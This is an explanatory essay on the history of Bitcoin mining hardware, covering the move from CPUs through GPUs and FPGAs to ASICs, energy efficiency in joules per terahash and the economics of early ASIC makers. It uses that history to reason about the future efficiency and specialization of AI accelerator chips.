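# What the history of crypto mining hardware suggests about the future of AI chips

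## What mining machines and AI chips compute, and how their efficiency is measured

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank. Thousands of computers each keep a copy of one shared ledger of payments, and Bitcoin mining adds new entries to it. Miners started in 2009 on ordinary personal computers and now fill warehouses with machines that can only mine. AI accelerators, the chips on which companies train and run AI models, started as adapted graphics processors, and more specialized designs have followed. Miners went through this shift first and left a detailed record of speeds, prices and power draw, so their history may help predict how fast AI chips will improve and who will make them. This matters to regulators too, because some laws apply to AI models above a set number of training operations (a compute threshold), and chip efficiency determines how much electricity those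 operations use.

### The mining calculation

Any digital currency has to stop people from spending the same coin twice. A bank does this by checking every payment. *Bitcoin*, a white paper published in 2008 under the pseudonym Nakamoto, proposed replacing the bank with proof of work. Anyone who wants to add a batch of payments (a block) to the record must first show that they did a lot of computing on it. To rewrite an old block, a cheat would have to redo the work for that block and every later one, and then overtake the honest miners.

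Bitcoin mining machines work by trial and error. They use a hash function, which turns any input into a number of fixed length. The same input always gives the same number, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. Bitcoin's hash function, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit number. Each block has an 80-byte header that includes a hash summarizing the payments, the hash of the previous block and a number the miner can change, called the nonce. The machine applies SHA-256 to the header, applies it again to the result, and checks whether the final number is below a target. If it isn't, the machine changes the nonce and tries again. Finding a nonce that works takes an enormous number of trials, but anyone else can check it with one. Miners call each trial a hash, and the number of trials per second is the hash rate.

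Taylor (2017), a computer engineer at the University of Washington, prints the whole loop in a few lines of code in *The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware*. The target is 65,535 × 2²⁰⁸ divided by a number called the difficulty. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, so a miner needs on average about 2³² hashes, or 4.3 billion, for each unit of difficulty. At the initial difficulty of 1, a handful of processor cores computing a total of 7 million hashes per second could find a block about every ten minutes. By mid-2026 the difficulty was about 125 trillion, according to *The State of Bitcoin Mining, H1 2026* (2026), a summary by the hardware vendor D-Central. At that difficulty, a block takes an average of 5.4 × 10²³ hashes. Finding one every ten minutes implies a network hash rate of about 890 exahashes per second (an exahash is 10¹⁸ hashes), reasonably close to the 929 that D-Central reports.

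Bitcoin's software adjusts the mining difficulty to keep blocks about ten minutes apart. According to *Block Chain*, a page of the Bitcoin developer guide, after every 2,016 blocks the software compares the time they took with two weeks (1,209,600 seconds) and scales the difficulty in proportion, by at most a factor of four in either direction. If miners doubled their machines overnight, blocks would arrive every five minutes and the next 2,016 would take one week. The difficulty would then double, returning the interval to ten minutes. Cook (2026), in *bitcoin mining difficulty*, plotted the ratio of hash rate to difficulty and found it roughly constant apart from noise, with a visible dip in mid-2021, when China cracked down on mining and machines went offline before the difficulty could adjust.

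The miner who finds a block collects its transaction fees and a reward in new bitcoins. The reward was 50 bitcoins in 2009 and halves every 210,000 blocks, or roughly every four years. It has been 3.125 since 2024. At 144 blocks a day, miners together receive about 450 new bitcoins daily, however many machines they run. A faster machine gets its owner a larger share of these coins and leaves less for everyone else, so miners have a strong reason to replace hardware even though the industry's total output stays on the same schedule.

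Double SHA-256 is about as convenient a workload as a chip designer can get. Each pass runs 64 rounds of additions, rotations and simple logic on 32-bit whole numbers. Every round needs the result of the one before, so a chip can't do the rounds of one hash simultaneously, but trials with different nonces are independent, and a chip can run as many side by side as it has room for. The input is tiny and almost never changes, so memory access rarely slows the circuits. The function doesn't change either, so a correct design will stay correct as long as Bitcoin keeps its rules.

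### Matrix multiplication and memory

An AI chip spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers. A neural network stores what it has learned in such tables, or matrices, whose entries are called weights. To use a weight, the chip multiplies it by an input number and adds the product to a running sum. The multiplication and the addition each count as one FLOP, an arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per weight per token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) applies this rule to Meta's LLaMA-3 70B, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The result is 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

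In training and when reading a user's prompt, the chip handles many tokens at once and uses each weight many times after fetching it from memory. When writing the answer, the model produces one token at a time, so the chip has to fetch the weights again for each. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, describe the parallel work as often limited by arithmetic and token-by-token generation as limited by memory. *GPUFREELINSCALELLM* (2026) reports that multiplying a matrix by a single column of numbers, the operation with the least reuse, took 92.1% of computing time during generation on one graphics processor and 74.4% on another.

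A simple bound, the roofline model, shows how much this matters:

operations per second ≤ the smaller of (peak operations per second) and (bytes per second from memory × operations per byte)

An imaginary chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion FLOP per second and memory that delivers 4 trillion bytes per second has to perform 250 operations on every byte it fetches to reach that peak. When it generates a token for one user, it performs two operations with each two-byte (16-bit) weight, or one operation per byte. This limits it to 4 trillion FLOP per second, or 0.4% of its peak. If it generates tokens for 100 users together, it uses each fetched weight for all of them, and the limit rises to 40%. Real systems gain less because each conversation also has its own stored record of earlier tokens, which, as Patel and Singh point out, the chip has to read separately.

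The imbalance between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has grown. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's graphics processors rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Memory access also uses far more energy than arithmetic. Patel and Singh put one 64-bit access to off-chip memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, against a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. These figures describe an old generation of chips (the 45 nm class), so the exact ratio is out of date, but Patel and Singh argue that the gap has not closed in step with improvements in logic. A better arithmetic circuit improves a mining machine almost directly, but in an AI chip it may just spend more time waiting for data.

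### Chip types and process nodes

A CPU, the central processor of an ordinary computer, can run any program. It uses much of its area and energy to run irregular programs quickly, for instance by reordering instructions as they run. Hashing is perfectly regular, so most of that circuitry is wasted when a CPU is used for mining.

A GPU, or graphics processor, has many simple arithmetic units that perform the same operation on different data. This design is slower for programs that branch a lot or consist of one long chain of steps, but the owner can still reprogram the chip. GPUs were originally designed for graphics, but these traits also suited mining and neural networks.

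An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the user can rewire after manufacture. Miners used FPGAs to lay out all 64 rounds of SHA-256 as a physical pipeline, which completed one trial per clock cycle. FPGAs are less convenient to use than programmable processors because fewer people can design circuits than write programs. They also lose some performance because rewirable circuits are bulkier than fixed ones. Taylor notes that FPGAs handled the rotations in SHA-256 well but the 32-bit additions poorly, and that it was hard for FPGAs to match mass-produced graphics cards on purchase price.

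An ASIC is a chip designed for one application, with its circuits fixed at the factory. A Bitcoin mining ASIC computes only double SHA-256, so if Bitcoin collapsed or changed its hash function, the machine would be scrap. The designer also has to pay the full design cost before selling any chips, so an ASIC only makes sense for a workload that is large and likely to last.

The term "ASIC" has a looser meaning in AI. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is an ASIC in the sense that Google designed it for neural networks, but it is programmable and can run model designs that didn't exist when the chip was made. Patel and Singh name two start-ups, d-Matrix and Etched, that have specialized further by designing chips specifically for the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Even these chips must handle changing weights and model sizes, so the term "ASIC" alone is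 a poor guide to how specialized an AI chip is.

All four types also improve when they move to a newer process node, regardless of how specialized they are. A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named by a length such as 28 nm or 3 nm, although the name no longer matches any particular dimension of the transistor. A newer node fits in more transistors and uses less energy each time one switches. Mining ASICs went from 130 nm to 3 nm by 2024, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025). Part of any gain in their efficiency therefore came from better manufacturing, and only the remainder, the specialization return, came from better design. Comparing ASICs on different nodes without separating the two overstates the benefit of specialization.

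### Units of efficiency

The standard measure for mining machines is joules per terahash (J/TH), the electricity they use for a trillion hashes. A watt is one joule per second, so dividing a machine's power by its hash rate gives the figure directly. The Antminer S9, a widely used mining machine from the manufacturer Bitmain, draws 1,323 W and computes 13.5 TH/s:

1,323 W ÷ 13.5 TH/s = 98 J/TH

Older texts often use watts per gigahash per second, which one multiplies by 1,000 to get J/TH.

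The corresponding measure for AI chips is FLOP per joule, or operations per second divided by watts. If the imaginary chip above draws 1,000 W, its peak efficiency is 10¹² FLOP per joule. Efficiency improves as J/TH falls but as FLOP per joule rises, so percentage changes in the two measures are not directly comparable. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance describes the fall in surveyed miners' energy use from 36.9 to 28.2 J/TH between June 2023 and June 2024 as a 24% increase in efficiency. Measured in hashes per joule, the counterpart of FLOP per joule, the same change is a 31% gain.

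Hashes cannot be sensibly converted into FLOPs, because the few thousand elementary operations in a double hash all act on whole numbers or single bits, while a FLOP is an operation on floating-point numbers. We can still compare the factor by which each kind of chip improved on its own measure, and how many years that took.

The efficiency figure also depends on which machines are counted. The newest machine shows what engineers can build, but the industry's electricity use depends on the installed fleet, meaning every machine plugged in at a given time. D-Central puts the best water-cooled machines of mid-2026 at about 9.5 J/TH. J.P. Morgan estimated that the whole network averaged 21.5 J/TH in the third quarter of 2025, as reported in Blockspace's *Bitcoin miners spent an estimated $2.1 billion on energy in Q3 2025*. The gap is far too large to be explained by the difference in dates.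 At Cook's round figure of one zettahash (10²¹ hashes) per second for February 2026, the fleet average implies 21.5 gigawatts, or 188 terawatt-hours over a year. That is very close to the preliminary Cambridge estimate of 190 terawatt-hours for December 2025, given in The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026). Using the newest machine's figure instead would give 83 terawatt-hours, less than half as much.

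Old machines stay on because they can still earn more than their electricity costs. In late August 2026, Hashrate Index (2026) put revenue at $136 per megawatt-hour for fleets under 14 J/TH and $51 for fleets between 25 and 38 J/TH. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* for estimating Bitcoin's power use assumes an average electricity price of $50 per megawatt-hour. At that price, the less efficient fleets barely cover their electricity, but a miner with cheaper power can keep running them for years. Fleet efficiency is less certain than machine specifications because nobody has a register of miners. For June 2024, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance got 28.2 J/TH from its survey and 25.3 J/TH from its model.

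A mining machine normally runs close to its rated speed because it spends little time waiting, although overclocking and operating conditions change its actual power use. An AI chip seldom reaches the peak speed in its specification during real work, and the share it does reach is called its utilization. A chip with a peak of 10¹² FLOP per joule that runs at 40% utilization while drawing full power delivers 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. Neither figure includes cooling and other building overheads. For mining sites, the Cambridge model's best guess adds 10% for these overheads.

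The peak also depends on the number format, which is how many bits represent each number in a calculation. Going from 16 bits to 8 or 4 makes the arithmetic circuits smaller and reduces memory traffic. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 35 at 4 bits. Shorter formats are also less precise. Patel and Singh describe how a few unusually large values can ruin a big model's output if everything is simply rounded to 8 bits, so engineers need workarounds. Miners can't trade precision for efficiency in this way, because a hash with one wrong bit is useless. Since AI chip manufacturers can raise the advertised operations per joule by quoting a shorter format, a fair comparison across years has to use the same format or state how much of the gain came from changing it.

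### Forecasting from a reference class

Using the history of one technology to predict another is a form of reference class forecasting, which grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Planners who estimate a project from its own details tend to be too optimistic, so with this method they start from what happened to similar projects. To estimate the cost of a new railway, they would first choose a class, such as all the railways completed in the past thirty years. They would then take the base rate from that class, for example how far the typical project overran its budget and how widely the results varied. Last, they would adjust for known differences, such as an unusually long tunnel.

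For AI chips, the reference class might be computing workloads that moved from general processors to specialized ones. The base rates would be the size of the first jump in efficiency, the pace of improvement afterwards and the number of manufacturers that survived. The adjustments would account for factors such as memory, programmability and number formats.

The main danger is in choosing the reference class. Bitcoin comes to mind because its hardware went from CPUs to GPUs to ASICs and AI seems to be following the same path, but a case picked for its resemblance to the target will naturally seem to confirm the resemblance. Taylor drew the connection in 2017, arguing that it makes economic sense to build specialized chips for a service once the total cost of ownership of its data centres (the purchase price plus power, cooling and housing over the machines' lives) becomes large enough. He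 cited Google's neural-network chips and research on video processing as further examples. His argument gives a reason to expect specialization, but not an estimate of how large the gains will be or when they will slow down, and one or two cases give hardly any idea of how widely those numbers vary. A railway planner with thirty past projects can see how often the typical overrun would have misled them, which isn't possible with Bitcoin alone.

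## 2009 to 2016: from ordinary processors to mining chips

Bitcoin miners changed hardware three times in the currency's first four years. They started on CPUs in January 2009 and moved to GPUs in autumn 2010. Some began using FPGAs in June 2011, and the first mining ASICs arrived in January 2013. By 2016, a leading mining machine used about 1/40,000 of the electricity per hash that a fast CPU had needed.

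Taylor is the main historian of this period. He reconstructed its early years largely from the hardware section of bitcointalk.org, a forum where miners posted designs, measurements and offers. His first account, *Bitcoin and The Age of Bespoke Silicon* (2013), describes how these enthusiasts organized and paid for a new chip industry, and his 2017 article extends the account to 16 nm chips.

The table below gives typical machines for each step, mostly with Taylor's figures. Taylor gives no power figure for the CPU, so the table uses 130 W, the figure for a related model in Bitcoin Wiki's *Non-specialized hardware comparison*, which lists miners' own measurements. The Block Erupter's price comes from *Bitcoin Mining and its Energy Footprint* (O'Dwyer and Malone, 2014). The figures for the HashFast and Monarch machines, and the power of Butterfly Labs' FPGA miner, come from Bitcoin Wiki's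 *Mining hardware comparison*. A gigahash (GH) is a billion hashes and a megahash (MH) is a million.

| Machine | Type and node | Date | Speed | Power | Price | Price per GH/s | J/TH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Core i7-990X | CPU, 32 nm | CPU mining from 2009 | 33 MH/s | 130 W | – | – | 3,900,000 |
| AMD Radeon HD 7970 | GPU, 28 nm | GPU mining from autumn 2010 | 675 MH/s | 200 W | $450 | $667 | 296,000 |
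| Butterfly Labs BitForce | FPGA | by 2012 | 832 MH/s | 80 W | $599 | $720 | 96,000 |
| Four-chip Spartan-6 board | FPGA, 45 nm | FPGA mining from June 2011 | 860 MH/s | 39 W | $1,060 | $1,233 | 45,000 |
| Avalon, first batch | ASIC, 110 nm | January 2013 | 66 GH/s | 600 W | $1,299 | $20 | 9,100 |
| ASICMiner Block Erupter | ASIC, 130 nm | 2013 | 330 MH/s | 2.5 W | $35 | $106 | 7,600 |
| Butterfly Labs Jalapeno | ASIC, 65 nm | 2013 | 4.5 GH/s | 30 W | $149 | $33 | 6,700 |
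| BitFury (chip only) | ASIC, 55 nm | mid-2013 | 2.5 GH/s | 2 W | – | – | 800 |
| HashFast Baby Jet | ASIC, 28 nm | after October 2013 | 400 GH/s | 440 W | $5,600 | $14 | 1,100 |
| Butterfly Labs Monarch | ASIC, 28 nm | 2014 | 700 GH/s | 490 W | $1,379 | $2 | 700 |
| Bitmain Antminer S9 | ASIC, 16 nm | 2016 | 13.5 TH/s | 1,323 W | $2,100 | $0.16 | 98 |

The first ASICs were only about five to seven times as energy-efficient as the best FPGA boards, but an Avalon machine cost about one-sixtieth as much per GH/s as the four-chip FPGA board. Taylor writes of "orders of magnitude" improvements in both cost and energy, but at first only cost improved that much.

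### CPUs and graphics cards

The first big gains came from software. Bitcoin Wiki lists an Intel Core i7 950 at 5.9 MH/s with the official Bitcoin program and 18.9 MH/s with a faster program at the same clock speed. Fast programs used the CPU's vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at a time. Programmers also found repeated work they could skip. SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte chunks, so hashing an 80-byte header takes two runs of the core routine, and hashing the result takes a third. The nonce is in the second chunk, so a miner can store the result of the first run (the midstate) and do only two runs per trial.

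Courtois, Grajek and Naik (2013), in *The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining*, found further shortcuts that reduced the work to at most 1.89 runs. This saves about 5% compared with two runs, which matters to a miner with a large electricity bill but is far less than the gains from new hardware.

Programs for mining on GPUs came out in September and October 2010. PC Perspective's *Analysis and Conclusions* (2011) attributes the GPU's advantage to the number of 32-bit operations it can do at once. A CPU core of the time could do at most eight per clock cycle, so a four-core chip at 3.4 GHz could do about 110 billion per second. AMD's Radeon HD 5850 had 1,440 small arithmetic units running at 725 MHz, so it could do about a trillion. The measured gap was a little larger. Bitcoin Wiki lists the four-core Core i7 2600K at 18.6 MH/s and the 5850 at between 241 and 331 MH/s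 at its standard clock speed, depending on the software.

GPUs were about 3 to 19 times as energy-efficient as CPUs, depending on the card. The Radeon HD 7970, released in early 2012, was about 13 times as efficient as the CPU in the table. Nvidia's GTX 570 ran at 157 MH/s on 219 W, or 1.4 million J/TH, which is less than three times as efficient as the CPU. Courtois and colleagues put CPUs at 4 million J/TH and AMD's Radeon 7790 at about 210,000, a factor of 19, but they also warned that some GPUs saved little electricity.

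GPUs spread quickly because anyone who could build a PC could build a mining rig. Taylor describes a standard design from the forums, in which five cards hung in the open air above one cheap motherboard and so shared the cost of the other parts. Each card drew up to 300 W, so five drew up to 1.5 kW. One miner's homemade data centre had a rack of 69 cards cooled by 12 box fans. At 300 W each, the cards would have needed about 21 kW. Household wiring couldn't supply that much, so larger operators moved to warehouses with cheap industrial electricity.

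Miners also learned to run chips at lower voltages. The energy needed to switch a transistor falls roughly with the square of the voltage, although the chip has to run more slowly. One entry on Bitcoin Wiki lists a Radeon 5850 at 0.95 volts computing 283 MH/s on 92 W, or 326,000 J/TH. An entry for the same card at standard settings works out to 627,000 J/TH. Better software explains part of the difference. ASIC designers later relied on low voltage too.

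### Why FPGAs didn't replace GPUs

The first FPGA miners were expensive for their speed. Hackaday's *FPGA bitcoin miner is probably the most power efficient* (2011) describes a $440 board that computed 100 MH/s on 6.8 W. Its designers hoped to reach 150 to 200 MH/s with the same chip, a Xilinx Spartan-6. Later boards reached 215 MH/s with it, so better circuit layouts more than doubled the chip's speed without any change in manufacturing. Putting four chips on one board saved on assembly and parts, and produced the 860 MH/s machine in the table.

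That board used less than a sixth of the electricity per hash of a Radeon 7970, but it cost nearly twice as much for the same speed. AMD made the 7970 in much larger volumes and on a newer process. By the table's figures, with electricity at 20 cents per kWh, each GH/s cost $1.42 a day to power on the GPU and $0.22 on the FPGA. The FPGA cost $566 more per GH/s to buy, so at a saving of $1.20 a day it took about 470 days to recover the difference. This fits Taylor's estimate of a year or two. At 10 cents per kWh, it would have taken more than two and a half years.

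Butterfly Labs, a company in Kansas, came closer to solving the problem. Its FPGA miner used twice as much power as the four-chip board but cost only $599. It cost $53 more per GH/s up front than the 7970 but saved $0.96 a day, so it made up the difference in under two months. Taylor thinks FPGAs would have replaced GPUs if ASICs hadn't come along.

ASICs soon overtook FPGAs. In June 2012, only a year after the first open-source FPGA miner, Butterfly Labs began taking orders for ASICs at $20 to $33 per GH/s. Once such machines arrived, nobody could count on an FPGA board still being profitable after a year or two. A graphics card was also a safer purchase, since its owner could sell it to a gamer. An FPGA mining board had far fewer other uses because it was designed with as little memory and as few connections as possible.

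### When miners unplug a machine

Once a miner has bought a machine, its purchase price no longer affects whether it is worth running. Taylor's rule is that the owner should unplug it when its daily revenue per GH/s falls below its daily energy cost per GH/s. Rent and staff also count in practice, but electricity is usually the main cost. The two sides are:

daily revenue = 86,400 × 10⁹ × coins per block × price of a coin ÷ (difficulty × 2³²)

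daily energy cost = watts per GH/s × 24 ÷ 1,000 × price per kWh

The first formula divides the number of hashes computed in a day at 1 GH/s by the average number needed to find a block, then multiplies the result by the block reward. It leaves out transaction fees, which were small at the time.

On 22 October 2013, according to Courtois and colleagues, the difficulty was about 268 million, a block paid 25 bitcoins and a bitcoin was worth nearly $200. One GH/s therefore earned about $0.38 a day. At 20 cents per kWh, the electricity for each GH/s cost $1.42 a day on a Radeon 7970, so its owner lost more than a dollar a day per GH/s by running it. To avoid a loss, the owner would have needed electricity at about 5 cents per kWh or less. On a CPU, the daily electricity for each GH/s would have cost almost $19. Butterfly Labs' FPGA miner also ran at a loss, at $0.46. The four-chip board, at $0.22,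 and the Block Erupter, at less than 4 cents, still earned more than their electricity cost.

The four-chip board's profit wouldn't last either. A difficulty of 268 million corresponds to a network of about 1,900 TH/s, but by then miners had around 3,000 TH/s running. Once the difficulty rose to match, the same GH/s would earn $0.24 a day, leaving the board with a margin of 2 cents.

O'Dwyer and Malone made a similar comparison over several years, using a lower electricity price of 10 cents per kWh. They found that a Core i7 never earned enough to cover its electricity costs during the period covered by their bitcoin price data, and that GPUs and FPGAs were close to break-even until mid-2013. Their FPGA result needs some caution because their example was a general-purpose development board that used 5 W to compute 5 MH/s, or 1 million J/TH, which is about 22 times as much energy per hash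 as the four-chip mining board used.

A mining machine also loses most of its earning power early. Taylor calculated that difficulty had grown by an average of 13.7% every two weeks over Bitcoin's history. At that rate, a machine mines about 57% of its lifetime coins in its first three months and another 25% in the next three. Owners can lower the voltage to run a machine profitably for a few more months, but this doesn't make up for coins missed at the start. Buyers therefore took a big risk on the delivery date.

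### The first three ASIC makers

Butterfly Labs was the first company to announce ASIC miners. In June 2012 it offered a small machine, the Jalapeno, for $149 and a large one for $30,000. Orders exceeded $250,000 on the first day. Taylor presumes that this income covered the roughly $500,000 needed for the masks, the patterned plates that a factory uses to print a chip. GlobalFoundries was to make the chip, a 65 nm design with 16 hashing pipelines.

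Butterfly Labs planned to ship in November 2012, but it had delays at the factory, in packaging and in its own work. The chip also consumed four to eight times as much power as planned, so the company had to redesign every machine. The Jalapeno shipped with two chips instead of one to reach its promised 4.5 GH/s. Butterfly Labs took almost until November 2013 to clear its backlog (Xie, Davidson and colleagues, 2018, *Extreme Datacenter Specialization for Planet-Scale Computing*). At Taylor's average rate of difficulty growth, a machine that arrived a year late would mine less than 4% of the coins it would have mined if it had arrived on time. A rising bitcoin price made up for some of this loss in dollars, but customers could have had that gain by buying bitcoins instead.

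Even with this power problem, the Jalapeno used less than a sixth as much electricity per hash as the best FPGA board. An error that large would make most chips uncompetitive, but the Jalapeno's advantage over older hardware was big enough to outweigh it.

ASICMiner started in July 2012, partly because its three Chinese founders didn't want Butterfly Labs to become the only supplier of Bitcoin ASICs and control the blockchain. They planned to run the chips themselves and pay the proceeds to shareholders. They answered hundreds of questions on the forums, then raised about $160,000 by selling shares on an online exchange that traded in bitcoins. They had final specifications by 22 September and posted photos of a packaged chip on 28 December. By 14 February 2013 they were running 2 TH/s of mining capacity, equivalent to about 3,000 Radeon 7970s.

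ASICMiner used the old 130 nm process and a simple design, with one pipeline that completed one hash per clock cycle, as in the FPGA miners. It ran its own data centre, so it could skip shipping and customer support, and Taylor credits this for its win in the race to large-scale deployment. The company later found it hard to expand the data centre and began selling hardware, including the Block Erupter, a USB stick with a single chip. In October 2013, its shares were worth 40 times their original price, measured in bitcoins.

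Avalon's best-known founder, N.G. Zhang, had already designed a successful FPGA mining board called Icarus. Avalon put 300 small 110 nm chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC into each machine and sold the first 300 machines in advance for $1,299, or 108 bitcoins. On 30 January 2013, the Bitcoin developer Jeff Garzik became the first customer to receive an ASIC mining machine. It mined about 15 bitcoins on its first day, a rate that would have paid for the machine in about a week. By late March, Avalon was charging 75 bitcoins, then worth $5,500, for a machine.

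In the early months of ASIC mining, Gizmodo reported that customers had only a few hundred Avalon machines, but that these had already made older hardware almost unviable. This is plausible because one Avalon matched nearly 100 Radeon 7970s. Courtois and colleagues report that the whole network grew from about 60 TH/s in April 2013 to 3,000 TH/s in October. They suspected that it was nevertheless using less electricity, and the arithmetic supports them. The April estimate of 982 megawatt-hours a day is an average of 41 MW, while the October hashing would have needed about 23 MW if it had all run on machines as efficient as a Block Erupter.

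### BitFury and the race to 16 nm

The first ASICs only had to beat GPUs and FPGAs, but after mid-2013 a new chip had to beat other ASICs. Taylor counts more than 37 separate attempts to build mining ASICs by 2017. Designers could improve the circuits, move to a newer process node, or do both. Several start-ups went straight to 28 nm, the same node as the latest graphics cards.

BitFury's 55 nm chip was more energy-efficient, at 800 J/TH, than the 28 nm machines from HashFast and CoinTerra, which used more than 1,100. Its designer, Valery Nebesny, laid out the circuits in detail (a "fully custom" layout) instead of letting software assemble them from a library of standard blocks. He also dropped the long pipeline, with separate hardware for each of the 64 rounds, that most mining chips had carried over from FPGAs. His "rolled" design reused the same hardware for each round and kept the data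 in place.

BitFury also introduced a cheaper way to power its chips. A chip runs at a much lower voltage than the power supply delivers, so mining machines normally need converters, which Taylor puts at 20% to 40% of a machine's cost. BitFury's design let builders wire chips in series, so that each chip received only part of the supply's voltage.

We can roughly estimate how much the design mattered. If moving from 55 nm to 28 nm halves the energy needed to switch a transistor, BitFury's design on 28 nm would have used about 400 J/TH. HashFast's and CoinTerra's chips used nearly three times that, but poor circuits were only part of the reason. Their chips were cheaper per hash than BitFury's and ran so hot that they needed water cooling, which suggests that their designers gave up some energy efficiency to get more speed from each chip. In the Block Erupter, for example, raising the voltage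 from 1.05 V to 1.15 V made the chip 19% faster, but by the square rule each hash would have used about 20% more energy.

The gap was also smaller in finished products. Bitcoin Wiki lists two USB miners from the BitFury family, the bi\*fury and the Blue Fury, at 850 and 1,000 J/TH, compared with 1,100 for HashFast's Baby Jet and about 1,300 for CoinTerra's machine. BitFury still had a head start of several months. By the time its rivals were ready, it had deployed huge numbers of 55 nm chips and was also shipping 28 nm ones, and both HashFast and CoinTerra later went out of business.

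A newer node didn't guarantee an improvement in other cases either. The Swedish company KnCMiner advertised its Neptune as the first machine with a 20 nm chip. It computed 3 TH/s on 2,100 W, or 700 J/TH, the same as Butterfly Labs' 28 nm Monarch. O'Dwyer and Malone list the pre-release Monarch at 600 GH/s on 350 W, or about 580 J/TH, so the final machine had fallen short of its own target. But BitFury's 55 nm chip lost its lead once Butterfly Labs, Bitmain and the Israeli company Spondoolies had reached about 700 J/TH at 28 nm. A good design could make up for one or two nodes, but only until competitors with better transistors also learned to design well.

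Miners reached 16 nm by mid-2015. The two main known survivors at that node were BitFury and Bitmain, which both ran their chips at very low voltages. Bitmain's machines were still rapidly becoming more efficient. According to Bitcoin Wiki, the Antminer S1, on sale by February 2014, used 2,000 J/TH. The S3 of mid-2014 used about 770, the S5 of early 2015 about 510, the S7 of September 2015 about 250, and the S9 of mid-2016 used 98. Newer nodes, better circuits and lower voltages together improved efficiency 20-fold in roughly two and a half years.

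The S9 was a shoebox-sized machine containing 189 chips. Each chip computed about 71 GH/s, as much as about 100 Radeon 7970 graphics cards, and used 7 W, less than a 20th of the power of one card. Capacity cost $0.16 per GH/s, compared with $667 per GH/s for the graphics card.

### Checking Taylor's ratios

Writers often repeat Taylor's comparisons between hardware generations, but some of these comparisons don't match the machine figures in the same article. He says the Block Erupter was 40 times as efficient as the Radeon 7970. This is correct if the card drew 200 W, as he writes in one place, but at the 300 W he gives for GPUs elsewhere, the Block Erupter was 59 times as efficient. He also says FPGAs were up to five times as efficient as GPUs. The four-chip FPGA board was 6.5 times as efficient at its listed 39 W, or about four times at the 60 W he gives elsewhere for four-chip miners.

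The largest mismatch in efficiency is for BitFury's 16 nm machines, which use about 70 J/TH. Taylor calls them 100 times as efficient as the first 130 nm ASICs and 8,000 times as efficient as GPUs. The first ratio is close to the calculated value of 108. But the machines are only 4,200 times as efficient as a Radeon 7970, or 6,300 times if the card draws 300 W. Taylor also puts the first ASICs at 40 times the efficiency of GPUs, and multiplying that by 100 gives 4,000, not 8,000. He may have been using an older card, since O'Dwyer and Malone's figure of 503,000 J/TH for the Radeon 5770 would give a ratio of about 7,200.

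An older card can't explain Taylor's claim that the network of July 2017 was equivalent to 3.2 billion high-end GPUs. That network computed 6 exahashes per second, which would take 8.9 billion Radeon 7970s, so each of the 3.2 billion cards would have to be nearly three times as fast as a 7970. Xie and colleagues, who include Taylor, gave the same 3.2 billion a year later. On any of these figures, the improvement from GPUs to 16 nm ASICs was still in the thousands. But individual machines are a better starting point than these ratios for calculating a rate of progress, and even then the choice of GPU alone is likely to change the answer by a factor of about two.

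### How crude chips beat the latest GPUs

A single Block Erupter chip, one of the first mining ASICs, had about half the speed of a Radeon 7970 and used one 80th of the power, even though ASICMiner made it on a 130 nm process that was more than ten years old and AMD made the 7970 at 28 nm. ASICMiner also had almost no money by the standards of the chip industry, and all three companies cared more about finishing quickly than about making the best possible design.

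This was possible because the calculation was fixed. A GPU has to run many different programs, so it must fetch and decode instructions and move intermediate results around before its arithmetic units can do useful work. The ASIC's designers knew every step in advance and could wire the output of each one directly to the input of the next. FPGA miners had already used the same kind of pipeline, but in bulkier, rewirable circuits. Each Spartan-6 on the four-chip board computed 215 MH/s on nearly 10 W, while ASICMiner's chip computed 330 MH/s on 2.5 W, despite being made on a much older process.

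Mining also needed hardly any memory. A chip could keep the midstate, the rest of the header and the current nonce in its own circuits, and had to communicate with the outside only to receive new work and report a successful hash. Its makers therefore didn't need to design a fast memory system or buy expensive memory chips. They also didn't have to persuade programmers to write software for it, because it ran only one program.

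Even Achronix (2019), which makes reprogrammable circuits (FPGAs), wrote in a paper promoting them for cryptocurrency mining that hard-wired circuits are the most efficient choice for Bitcoin, because the algorithm never changes. Taylor saw the early ASICs as evidence that customers with a specific need could develop better chips for it than the established manufacturers were offering. ASICMiner went from founding to a working data centre in a little over seven months, with about $160,000 from its share sale.

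## 2011 to 2022: currencies designed to keep custom chips out

Bitcoin's calculation never changes and needs almost no memory, so small companies could beat the latest graphics cards with crude chips. The designers of several later currencies tried to remove those conditions because they wanted people to be able to mine on ordinary computers and feared that whoever controlled the best ASICs could control the currency. Popular comparisons between mining and AI usually leave out these currencies, which come closer than Bitcoin to testing what makes a specialized chip worthwhile.

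ProgPoW, a proposal on Ethereum Improvement Proposals, the site where developers suggest changes to the currency Ethereum, defines "ASIC resistance" as the gap in efficiency between custom hardware and hardware with wider uses. No calculation can close that gap completely, because a designer can always copy a CPU or GPU and leave out the parts that the calculation doesn't use. The proposal estimates how much an ASIC could gain on each calculation:

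| Calculation | Best-known currency | Memory needed | Estimated ASIC gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | Bitcoin | almost none | 1,000× |
| scrypt | Litecoin | 32–128 kB | 1,000× |
| Equihash | Zcash | about 150 MB | 100× |
| CryptoNight | Monero, until 2019 | 2 MB | 50× |
| Ethash | Ethereum, until 2022 | several GB | 2× |
| ProgPoW | proposed for Ethereum | several GB | 1.1–1.2× |

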